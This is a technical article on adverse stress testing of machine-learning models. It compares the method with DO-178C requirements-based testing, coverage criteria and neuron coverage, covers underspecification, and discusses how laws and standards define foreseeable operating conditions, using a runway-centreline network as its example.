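# Adverse Stress Testing of Machine-Learning Models under Foreseeable Conditions

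## What adverse stress testing is

In adverse stress testing, engineers run a trained machine-learning model under difficult conditions that are foreseeable in use, such as darkness, fog or a degraded sensor, and measure how far its performance falls. Most of the method comes from work on aircraft and road vehicles, where a camera-based function may work well for months in clear daylight before it first has to operate on a wet night. The method also applies to other models, such as a language model whose search tool stops responding halfway through a task.

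Adverse stress testing supplements requirements-based testing, in which engineers derive every test case from a written requirement and trace it back to that requirement. Requirements-based testing suits software whose behaviour engineers specify in advance, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from training on examples.

### Training, held-out data and the average score

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units joined by links. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a non-linear function (for instance, one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result on. In supervised learning, engineers collect examples together with the right answers: images of a runway, say, with the aircraft's true position for each. A training program runs the examples through the network, measures how far the outputs lie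 from the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training usually takes many. For a network that outputs numbers, a common measure of error is the mean squared error,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $N$ is the number of examples. Because of the squaring, one error of 4 metres counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 metre.

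A network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so engineers hold some examples back and score the finished network on those. Guidance such as the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* requires test data that share nothing with the training data and that cover all the defined operating scenarios. Ordinary practice usually meets the first requirement. The second is much harder to meet because held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, so cases that are rare or missing in training are also rare or missing in the test.

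*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that an average over test data hides the failures that matter most. The average gives every example the same weight, ignores context and treats all errors as equally bad. A stop-sign detector is penalized as much for missing a sign on an empty road as for missing one beside a group of cyclists. The paper also points out that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%.

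A rare condition can have little effect on a model's overall accuracy, even if the model performs badly in it. Suppose a test set holds 9,900 images taken in clear weather and 100 taken in fog, and a classifier gets 9,850 of the clear images right but only 40 of the foggy ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.9%, compared with 99.5% on the clear images alone, although it gets most of the foggy images wrong. Foggy images make up only 1% of the test set, so getting all of them wrong could not lower overall accuracy by more than one percentage point.

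A slice is the part of the test data that shares one condition, such as all the foggy images. Reporting the score for each slice would expose the weakness in this example with almost no extra work, but this is only possible for conditions that somebody has already collected and labelled. Stress testing starts when the test set has no foggy images and the engineers have to collect or make some.

### The term and its definition

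No published standard appears to define the exact phrase "adverse stress testing". *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on the robustness of neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines "testing" and "robustness" but not the full phrase. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposes "extensive stress testing" for AI components in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) but does not define the term.

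The parts of the phrase have settled uses. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024) uses *stress testing* to mean evaluating a model's reliability by identifying, modelling and simulating challenging scenarios. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, counts behaviour in *adverse* or off-nominal situations as part of a model's robustness. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA-sponsored GE report by Paul, Prince and colleagues, requires training data to include all known non-adversarial variations that can affect a network's output under *foreseeable* operating conditions. Adverse stress testing can therefore be defined as testing a trained model under difficult but foreseeable conditions to find where and how its performance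 fails.

Foreseeable operating conditions are the external and internal conditions in which people will use a system, including all known normal and abnormal ones. For a camera on an aircraft, the external conditions include light and weather, and the internal ones include a dirty lens or a sensor that has drifted out of calibration. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated ranges of conditions within which a system is designed to work. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires applicants to define the ODD rigorously and verify it. Foreseeable conditions can still fall outside the ODD. For example, a designer may restrict a landing aid to daylight, but a delayed flight could foreseeably arrive at dusk.

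An adverse condition is one that arises without hostile intent and makes the model's task harder. Conditions such as fog vary in strength, so testers define severity levels, in physical units where possible. The levels for fog might be visibility of 800, 400 and 200 metres instead of "light", "medium" and "heavy". Physical units let someone compare the test with weather records or repeat it on another model.

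An adverse condition does not always produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data. If the training set contains many night images, another night image is hard but similar to the training data. Conversely, a new camera with a different colour response may produce images that look clear to a person but are unlike anything in the training set.

Adverse stress tests measure robustness. ISO/IEC defines it as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish. It is more useful to treat robustness as the degree to which a model maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings vary. ISO/IEC's own workflow in effect does this, since its first step is to determine how robust the system needs to be. A claim of robustness should also specify the type of variation, because a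 model that performs well on blurred images may perform badly on images with glare.

### How it differs from other tests

Adverse stress testing is most often confused with testing on adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately built to make the model fail. In the best-known kind, an attacker finds and applies the tiny pixel changes that do the most damage, so that the network's output changes completely but a person notices nothing. ISO/IEC treats this weakness as a built-in malfunction of deep networks that known countermeasures reduce only to a certain degree. Fog may also alter every pixel in an image, but nobody has selected the alterations that hurt this particular network most. Good results against one are therefore weak evidence about the other. Engineers can also estimate the frequency of fog from weather records and use it to decide how much a failure matters, whereas the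 frequency of attacks depends on what attackers want and know. A worn runway marking is an adverse condition, but it becomes an adversarial input if a saboteur repaints it to mislead the camera.

Load testing, a kind of stress testing done on servers, has little in common with adverse stress testing of models. Engineers send a server more and more requests until it slows down or stops, and they measure its capacity or response time. The individual requests can be trivial. A neural network that fails in fog usually still produces its output on time, but the output is wrong.

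Adverse stress testing borrows the idea of a severe but plausible scenario from bank stress tests. A financial supervisor describes a recession of this kind and has banks calculate whether their capital would survive it. A bank's test projects its balance sheet through a hypothetical economy, whereas an engineer can run the actual model on actual inputs, thousands of times if necessary.

The University of York describes formal verification as the use of mathematical techniques to give irrefutable evidence that a model satisfies formally specified properties. A proof can cover every input in a stated region, such as every image that differs from a given one by less than some amount per pixel, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody ran. But a proof needs a property that engineers can write as mathematics, and "still works in fog" is hard to write that way. Size is another obstacle.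 According to Agogino's NASA slides, *AI Verification Tools*, even small image processors have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many systems are too complex to verify formally. The US Department of Defense (2025) presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing, and an ISO/IEC draft similarly describes statistical methods as complementary to others.

### What "non-traditional" means

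Aviation documents often describe machine learning as "non-traditional" software. Paul and colleagues use the term for software that engineers cannot assure with existing guidelines and standards. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning also rules out relying on traditional aviation design assurance for machine learning. The main existing standard is DO-178C, which dates from 2011 and governs software on board aircraft.

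The traditional methods also cover bad conditions. Engineers who certify conventional aircraft software evaluate equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. With a neural network, however, engineers cannot trace a written requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it, because no one can identify the weights responsible. Only the learned function is non-traditional, and the FAA regards the code and hardware that execute a finished model as entirely traditional engineering.

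The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Adverse stress testing as defined above suits learned AI because its results apply only to the weights tested, so a retrained model needs testing again.

### A network that locates the runway centreline

In the GE report, Paul and colleagues consider a hypothetical system that would use camera images to control an aircraft after touchdown. It would align the aircraft's nose with the runway and bring the aircraft to a controlled stop, perhaps with no pilot able to take over. They assume that its failure could be catastrophic, which puts it at level A, the strictest of aviation's design assurance levels.

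The system is built around a neural network with two outputs: the crosstrack position $d$, which is the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline in metres, and the heading angle $\theta$ between the aircraft's long axis and the centreline, in degrees. A perfectly aligned aircraft has $d = 0$ and $\theta = 0$. A flight management system would use both numbers to calculate steering corrections.

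The images come from a public Stanford dataset. Its creators used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to move a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, and recorded one image per second from a camera on the right wing. They then shrank the images drastically:

1. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. They resized each image to 128 by 256 pixels and converted it to greyscale.
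3. They divided it into 128 boxes of 16 by 16 pixels and replaced each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which left an image of 8 by 16 pixels.
4. They shifted all the pixel values so that their average was 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The creators used such tiny images because they wanted a network simple enough to analyse with Marabou, a formal verification tool for proving properties of neural networks.

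The network has four layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons, followed by two outputs. The first layer has one neuron for each of the 8 × 16 input pixels. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and each neuron after the input layer has a bias, the network has 2,290 parameters. Training ran for 200 epochs and minimised the combined mean squared error of the two outputs. The creators sorted the images by ambient condition into groups of nearly equal size.

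| Condition | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 44,786 | 6,588 |
| Afternoon | 44,879 | 6,595 |
| Overcast | 44,544 | 6,561 |
| Night | 45,118 | 6,652 |
| All | 179,327 | 26,396 |

They trained one network on each condition and a fifth, the "ALL" model, on all of them. Paul and colleagues base their study on the ALL model. Whether an image is out of distribution depends on the model as well as the image. A night image is out of distribution for the network trained only on afternoon images, but not for the ALL model. Training on a condition evidently does not make it easy, though, since the ALL model's error at night is several times its error in any other condition, despite more than 45,000 night images in training.

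Night images make up a quarter of this test set, so they count for a quarter of any pooled score, whatever share of real landings happens after dark. The four conditions are labels without severity levels, so "night" covers both a moonlit runway and one whose lights have failed. There is no slice for fog, snow or a smeared lens, and every image shows the same runway from the same simulated aircraft. The dataset serves its purpose of training a network, but a tester would need much more data to assess a foggy landing somewhere else.

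### The order of the work

Stress testing starts with choosing the conditions. For the runway network, these might include dusk, fog, glare from wet tarmac and a dirty lens. Engineers then set severity levels, decide which conditions to combine and set the limits that the model must meet. Next they produce the inputs by filming real landings, rendering new scenes in a simulator or altering existing images, and check that the inputs are realistic. The number of combinations grows quickly, so they use a search program to find the ones most likely to cause a failure. Finally, they compare the results for each condition or combination with its limit. A sideways error that is harmless at walking pace may take an aircraft off the runway at landing speed, so engineers have to base the limits on the whole system and how it is used.

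If the model fails, the team may retrain it, narrow its operational design domain (ODD) or add a monitor that rejects bad images, and then test again. ISO/IEC's general workflow for assessing robustness also returns to an earlier step whenever a test misses its objective. Finally, the team puts the results, including the failures, into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

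## What requirements-based testing shows and what it leaves open

Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements for what the software must do, derive tests from them, and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. The amount of evidence required depends on the software level, which a system safety assessment sets between A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and E, where a failure would not affect safety.

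### From requirements to test cases

Suppose a conventional program receives an aircraft's sideways offset $d$ and heading angle $\theta$ and warns the crew when the aircraft strays from the runway centreline. Engineers begin with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, such as "The software shall warn the crew when the aircraft leaves the safe corridor." They then refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code directly, such as "The software shall set WARN to true when $|d|$ exceeds 5 metres or $|\theta|$ exceeds 10 degrees."

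Some low-level requirements add behaviour not found in the higher-level requirements, such as a short delay that stops the warning from flickering. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes from the previous edition, engineers must give a reason for each one and pass it to the system safety assessment.

Testers then write test cases from the requirements. As Chen explains, each requirement needs both normal and robustness cases. In a normal-range case for the warning program, testers might feed in an offset of 2 metres and expect no warning, or 6 metres and expect one. In a robustness case, they feed in something that should not arrive, such as an offset of 4,000 metres or no value. The expected result must again come from a requirement, such as a requirement to report a sensor fault. Testers need only a few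 values in each range. The same comparison handles every offset up to 5 metres, so after trying 0, 2 and 5 metres, they have little reason to try 3.1.

Engineers also keep trace data, which link requirements, code and tests in both directions. A reviewer can start from a requirement and check that some code implements it and some test exercises it, or start from a line of code and check that a requirement justifies it. Trace data also link test cases to test procedures and procedures to results, so the reviewer can find planned tests that nobody ran. Tests must cover high-level requirements at levels A to D and low-level requirements at levels A to C.

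### Structural coverage

A program can pass all of these tests and still do things that no requirement asks for. For example, a programmer might have added a branch that silences the warning below 20 knots. If every test ran at 60 knots, the program would still pass them all.

Structural coverage analysis looks for code of this kind by measuring which parts of the program ran during the requirements-based tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the drafters of DO-178B, the previous edition, added this analysis because requirements-based testing alone could not rule out unintended functions. When the analysis finds code that never ran, engineers have to work out whether a test or requirement is missing or the code should not be there. They may not write a test from the code just to make it run, because such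 a test would tend to treat whatever the code does as correct and could never reveal a function that the programmer forgot to write.

The standard sets stricter coverage criteria at higher levels. In the table below, A stands for "the offset exceeds 5 metres" and B for "the heading angle exceeds 10 degrees", so the correct decision is "A or B".

| Criterion | Levels | What the tests must do | Sufficient tests (A, B) | A faulty decision that would pass |
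|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A–C | Run every statement | (true, false) | Always warn |
| Decision coverage | A–B | Also make each decision come out both true and false | (true, false), (false, false) | Warn on A only |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | A | Also show that each condition independently affects the outcome | (true, false), (false, true), (false, false) | Warn if exactly one of A and B is true |

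Modified condition/decision coverage gives up some thoroughness to reduce the number of tests. Testing every combination of $n$ independent conditions takes $2^n$ tests, whereas this criterion can need as few as $n+1$. In a sample of about 20,000 logical expressions from level A airborne software, Hayhurst and colleagues report two with 36 or more conditions. Exhaustively testing 36 independent conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests per second, while modified condition/decision coverage could need as few as 37 tests.

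Tests can meet even this criterion and still miss a serious error. The faulty program in the last row gives no warning when the aircraft is both far from the centreline and pointing away from it. A tester working from the requirement would probably try that case, which is why DO-178C uses coverage to judge requirements-based tests, not to replace them.

### Where each step weakens for a learned model

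The runway network described earlier calculates $d$ and $\theta$ from a camera image. Engineers can write requirements for its outputs, and Paul and colleagues write system, high-level and low-level requirements for their runway system. A requirement can limit the error in $d$ to a set number of metres, but nobody knows how to write the low-level requirements for calculating $d$ from pixels to that accuracy.

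In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse (2021) argue that no text or model can define every way a runway may look in different weather and light and through different sensors. Developers therefore collect images, perhaps millions, in the hope that the data will cover what the requirements omit. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as the specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

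This also makes it harder to justify using one test case to represent similar inputs. In the warning program, an offset of 2 metres could represent nearby offsets because the tester knew that the same comparison handled them all. The National Academies explain that safety with a learned model depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples should produce an output between their labels, a property called smoothness. Some learning algorithms do not reliably behave this way.

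If a network has only a few inputs, testers can mostly avoid relying on the assumption. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) suggests testing the whole input range of some simple systems at high resolution. Four numerical inputs with 100 values each make 100 million combinations, and a computer can test them all. The runway network's input has 128 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{128}$ possible images, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, which is too many to test.

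Traceability fails more completely, because engineers cannot trace requirements to weights or, as Cofer points out, to individual lines of code. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe European guidance under which developers should document how each model came from its data and training runs. These records help an engineer find the images behind an error, but they cannot show that every weight serves an intended purpose.

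Structural coverage is also meaningless for neural networks because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. The code that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and the same lines run whether the runway is clear or foggy. Coverage would be just as high if the weights were random.

A tester could try to cover combinations of neurons instead. The runway network has 32 neurons between its input and its outputs. If each can be on or off, there are up to $2^{32}$ patterns (about 4.3 billion), although many may be impossible. Even testing every possible pattern would not prove the network correct, because many different images can produce the same pattern.

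In a conventional program, unintended behaviour often has its own branch, like the one that silences the warning below 20 knots. In a network, the same weights produce the intended and the unintended behaviour. Cofer gives the example of a collision-avoidance network that he and his colleagues examined with the verification tool Marabou. The network always turned the aircraft away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an incoming aircraft at the minimum distance, a failure that a search for unexecuted code would not have revealed.

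These losses matter most at the higher software levels. Level D software needs no structural coverage. Cofer proposes treating low-criticality networks as black boxes, testing them against requirements and adding some documentation of the data and the operational design domain (ODD).

### Neuron coverage

Researchers tried to repair structural coverage by measuring the activity of neurons instead of lines of code. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). A test set $T$ covers a neuron if at least one input raises the neuron's output above a chosen threshold $t$:

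$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons } n \text{ with } \phi(x,n) > t \text{ for some } x \in T}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

Here $\phi(x,n)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. Their program altered inputs to make several networks trained for the same task produce different outputs, and to activate neurons that earlier inputs had left inactive. It found thousands of errors, including steering decisions that would have driven a car into a guard rail.

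*DeepGauge* (2018), by Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, made the measure finer. They divided the range of each neuron's output on the training data into equal sections and counted how many the test set reached. If a neuron's output ran from 0 to 10 in training and the range had ten sections, test outputs of 3.2 and 3.7 would cover only one. They used a separate measure to count outputs beyond the training range.

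Later work undermined the idea that higher coverage makes a better test set. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the errors found by such programs probably came from their deliberate search for damaging inputs rather than from the coverage they reached. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the idea directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They generated test sets with increasing neuron coverage and found that the sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured certain output classes.

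The unnatural inputs are a particular problem for stress testing, which is about conditions that could occur in use. There is also no reason why an unusual neuron output should correspond to an untested function, the way an unexecuted line of code does. Cofer still lists one form of neuron-based coverage among promising tools, but that form uses patterns of neuron activity that imply a desirable property of the output.

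### Equal scores and different behaviour

Engineers who cannot judge a network by its structure cannot rely on its score on held-out data alone either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks with almost the same score can behave differently under stress. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data.

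They illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. The pair $\beta = 1.25$ and $D = 1$ gives a growth rate of 0.25 per day, as does the pair $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 10$. Both fit the early data equally well, but the first implies that about 2% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 36%. The fitting program may return either pair, depending on its starting point.

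To find out whether large networks have the same problem, the researchers trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They checked that the models had nearly equal held-out scores and then stress-tested them. They were looking for differences between the models, because a uniform drop in scores would have meant only that the new conditions were hard.

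For image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, that differed only in the final stage of training. The stress tests included ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to ordinary photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets, both in percentage points. The ImageNet-C results are for corruptions at the highest severity.

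| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 models varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A model two standard deviations below the average would classify about 15% of pixelated images correctly, compared with about 24% for a model two standard deviations above it. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which model would do better on pixelated ones, and accuracy on one type of corruption only weakly predicted accuracy on another.

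The medical results are similar but come from less data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The models differed more on these 287 images than on the 3,712 standard test images, by more than the sample sizes would easily explain (p = 0.007). For ten versions of a skin-disease classifier, accuracy within some skin types varied more than overall accuracy. The researchers treat that result as exploratory, since only the variation for one skin type seemed unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03).

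They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on most of the stress tests, which added things like spelling errors and irrelevant phrases. The standard score gave some indication of accuracy on misspelled text (a rank correlation of about 0.4), but almost none of accuracy on HANS (0.07), a test built to catch models that rely on the words two sentences share.

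These models are old, and the study does not measure how much the seed matters in current ones. Other researchers have used similar stress tests to show underspecification in medical imaging, language inference and clinical prediction, according to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025). However, Miller, Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that, across a wide range of models, higher held-out accuracy usually went with higher accuracy under changed conditions, although the link was weaker for some artificial corruptions and one set of medical images.

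The two findings are compatible. BiT beats ResNet-50 in every row of the table, so the held-out score helps in choosing between a weak model and a much stronger one, but not among 50 models that all score about 75.9%. All 50 would meet a requirement to classify at least 75% of held-out images correctly, including the ones that do worst on pixelated images. Engineers therefore have to stress test the exact weights they intend to install, even if they have tested another model from the same training process.

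### Why average scores discourage the search for corner cases

Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that testing by average score not only hides rare failures but also discourages developers from looking for corner cases, which are rare situations or combinations that may cause severe harm. When a test only has to produce an error rate, developers don't have to check which examples failed or whether those examples have something in common.

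The earlier example, with 9,900 clear images and 100 foggy ones, illustrates this incentive. The classifier got 40 of the foggy images right. Suppose a change to the model corrects 30 errors on clear images but causes 20 new ones in fog. The change looks like an improvement because overall accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points, but accuracy in fog falls from 40% to 20%. Training creates a similar pressure because it usually minimises the average error. The National Academies describe how learning methods trade off performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones.

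Rostamzadeh and colleagues say that testing on a different dataset does not fully solve the problem, because the result is usually another average. They contrast this with ordinary software testing, in which a developer who knows what the code should do designs cases to break it. Language researchers once worked in a similar way. A 1986 proposal combined a random sample of sentences with deliberate rewordings, but the field turned to held-out test sets after statistical methods succeeded in the 1990s.

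The paper is an argument and does not measure how developers behave. Some researchers were already looking for weaknesses with benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge such work but regard it as separate efforts that most development teams treat as optional. They propose designing tests for particular corner cases, ranking them by the severity of a failure, and including cases where the model works with other components.

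### What each method supplies

Requirements-based testing gives a team a finite list of checks, each with an expected result. The team knows when it has finished, and it can discover that a required function is missing. Stress testing has no such list, because a team can always add another kind of weather or a slightly thicker fog. The team also cannot judge from a measured fall in accuracy whether the model is acceptable until someone sets a limit.

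Requirements-based testing also works well for everything around the network. In the runway system, engineers can use it to check that the camera software crops images correctly, that results arrive on time and that the flight management system handles a missing value. A stress test might show a poor result without revealing that an incorrectly cropped image had caused it. Requirements-based testing also suits the program that runs the finished network on the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this program may behave slightly differently from the one used in training, so engineers can require the two to agree within a stated tolerance.

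Stress testing reveals behaviour that nobody specified. It can show that the error in $d$ grows slowly as visibility falls to 400 metres and then jumps, or that one of two equally accurate networks is much worse in glare. It can also show that a condition matters before anyone has written a requirement for it. Engineers can then turn a failure found this way into a new requirement, which gives later versions of the model a fixed test to pass.

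A stress test does not always need a detailed specification of the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive evaluations, in which testers change an input in a way that should not affect the output and compare the two results. Adding fog to a runway image does not change the aircraft's position, so the network should give about the same offset. The comparison cannot catch an error that is the same for both images, so testers still need some images with known aircraft positions.

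### Whether DO-178C robustness testing already covers this

Stress testing has the same purpose as the robustness testing that DO-178C already requires, so an experienced aviation engineer might consider it only a new name for existing practice. European rules, as Vidot and colleagues summarise them, require aircraft systems to perform safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions, whether or not they use machine learning. Conventional certification also covers degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics, and Cofer compares tests near the edge of a network's ODD to DO-178C robustness cases.

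But DO-178C ties robustness tests to requirements. Some users of the previous edition thought robustness tests were additions to the requirements-based ones. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* calls this a misinterpretation and explains that the new edition corrected it by requiring every test, normal or robustness, to come from a requirement. Adverse stress testing is much closer to the rejected reading. If no requirement mentions glare from wet tarmac, DO-178C robustness testing gives no reason to test for it, but a stress tester may try it because runways get wet.

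The inputs often differ as well. Many robustness cases use invalid inputs, such as an offset of 4,000 metres, and the software should reject them or report a fault. A foggy image is usually a valid input, because every pixel lies within its permitted range. If the ODD includes that density of fog, the network has to find the centreline.

The difference shrinks once engineers know which conditions matter. If they require the error in $d$ to stay below 1 metre at a visibility of 400 metres, the stress test for that condition becomes an ordinary requirements-based test, and DO-178C's rules for tracing and reviewing it apply with little change. But engineers must first find out that this network starts to fail at a visibility of 400 metres, and a robustness test derived from existing requirements may never reveal that.

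## Deciding which operating conditions are foreseeable

A stress test can reveal that a network starts to fail at a visibility of 400 metres only if someone has decided to test it in fog. Several laws and standards make engineers responsible for "foreseeable" conditions, misuse or collisions. The word covers something different in each, and most leave the system's builders to list what is foreseeable.

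### What "foreseeable" means in law and in standards

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules covers equipment on large aeroplanes. Until 2024, required equipment had to perform its intended functions "under any foreseeable operating condition". The FAA then reworded the rule to match the European one, so the equipment must now perform as intended under "the airplane operating and environmental conditions". Under European guidance, these include the whole normal operating envelope, abnormal and emergency procedures, and outside conditions that crews can reasonably expect, such as turbulence, lightning and rain. Certification standards and precedent limit how severe the outside conditions have to be, so engineers rarely have to decide for themselves how strong a lightning strike to design for. Precedent helps much less with sun glare, because authorities have little experience of approving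 systems that steer by camera.

In 2019, a working group set up by the FAA published the Overarching Properties, a proposed alternative basis for approving aircraft systems. An applicant must show that the written intended behaviour matches what the stakeholders want (Intent), that the system behaves as written under foreseeable operating conditions (Correctness), and that anything else in the system has no unacceptable impact (Innocuity). Daw and Holloway explain in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that foreseeable operating conditions include "all known normal and abnormal conditions". This definition has no frequency limit, so it covers very rare conditions that somebody knows about but not common ones that nobody has noticed. It does not specify whose knowledge matters. Applicants must keep a record of the conditions. They must also state the framework's assumption that stakeholders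 know enough to express what they want, but they do not have to justify it.

In the European Union's AI Act, foreseeability applies mainly to what people do. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a crew might switch on a daylight-only landing aid at dusk. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and this kind of misuse. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use given in promotional material, so advertising a product for all weathers makes bad weather part of its intended purpose. Cars and aircraft largely fall under their own safety laws, but the definitions are still useful to testers.

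ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation. In the standard, a *triggering condition* is a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Low sun that makes a camera miss a lorry is an example. Developers classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, then try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones. This goes further than the Overarching Properties definition because developers must also look for conditions that nobody has listed.

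Two other road-vehicle texts combine foreseeability with preventability. Under ISO 34502 (2022), which covers automated driving on motorways, developers use traffic data to identify reasonably foreseeable scenarios and compare the vehicle with a competent and careful driver. Under UN Regulation 157, a system that keeps a car in its lane without the driver's attention must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Preventability limits the manufacturer's responsibility but doesn't affect which situations occur on the road.

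| Text | What has to be foreseeable | Who draws up the list | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1309 | Operating and environmental conditions | The company applying for approval, guided by precedent | The FAA or its European counterpart |
| Overarching Properties | All known normal and abnormal conditions | The stakeholders | The approving authority |
| EU AI Act | Risks and misuse | The provider | The provider or an outside assessment body, then market regulators |
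| ISO 21448 | Triggering conditions and misuse | The developer | Reviewers chosen by the developer, unless a law adds others |
| ISO 34502 | Driving scenarios | The developer, from traffic data | As for ISO 21448 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Collisions | Partly the regulation itself, partly the manufacturer | The approval authority and its technical service |

Almost everywhere, then, the company that wants approval writes the first version of the list, although it must pay to test every condition on it. For the runway project, Paul and colleagues want a wider group, including the customer, safety engineers, system engineers, AI engineers and representatives of the regulator, to specify, audit and agree on the conditions at different levels of detail. A customer might name the airports, for instance, a safety engineer the visibility at which a wrong output becomes dangerous, and an AI engineer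 the loss of contrast that this visibility causes in an image. Omissions are much more expensive to correct if the regulator joins only after the tests.

### Building the list

Identifying foreseeable conditions starts with the intended use and the operational design domain (ODD), because a team that starts from the images it already has will tend to list only the conditions those images show. Each later source adds candidate conditions that the earlier ones are likely to miss.

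1. **Intended use and ODD.** The team writes down where, when and by whom the system will be used, with a range for each condition. It then adds foreseeable departures from that range, such as the flight that arrives after dusk.
2. **Hazard assessment.** Engineers work backwards from harm. Paul and colleagues take each function of the runway system and consider how it could stop working, or give wrong results without anyone noticing, in each phase of flight. For every such failure, the team can ask what would bring it about. A strip of glare that resembles a painted centreline could cause an undetected steering error.
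3. **Operating and weather records.** Airport weather reports supply frequencies for fog, rain and snow. Maintenance logs show how long a lens usually stays dirty.
4. **Incident reports.** These include near misses and accidents involving other companies' products, because low sun affects everyone's cameras.
5. **Sensor limits.** A camera's specifications give the light levels and temperatures at which its image degrades. They can point to trouble that no weather station records, such as condensation inside the lens.
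6. **Expert review.** Pilots, drivers and maintenance staff read the list and add what is missing. At least one reviewer should come from outside the project.

The runway system's intended use greatly affects which conditions are foreseeable. Paul and colleagues describe autonomous landing as a possible backup when pilots are incapacitated, citing Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. An unconscious pilot cannot divert to an airport with better weather. Limiting the operational design domain to clear daylight would make the network easier to approve but would leave the system unavailable in many of the emergencies it is meant for.

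The requirements add another candidate condition, the view from the air. The system must compute the aircraft's angle to the runway during approach and landing, and in the hazard assessment, landing begins with the flare, when the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown. The public dataset shows an aircraft moving along the runway, so the team would have to add the view from the air to its list or limit the requirement to the time after touchdown.

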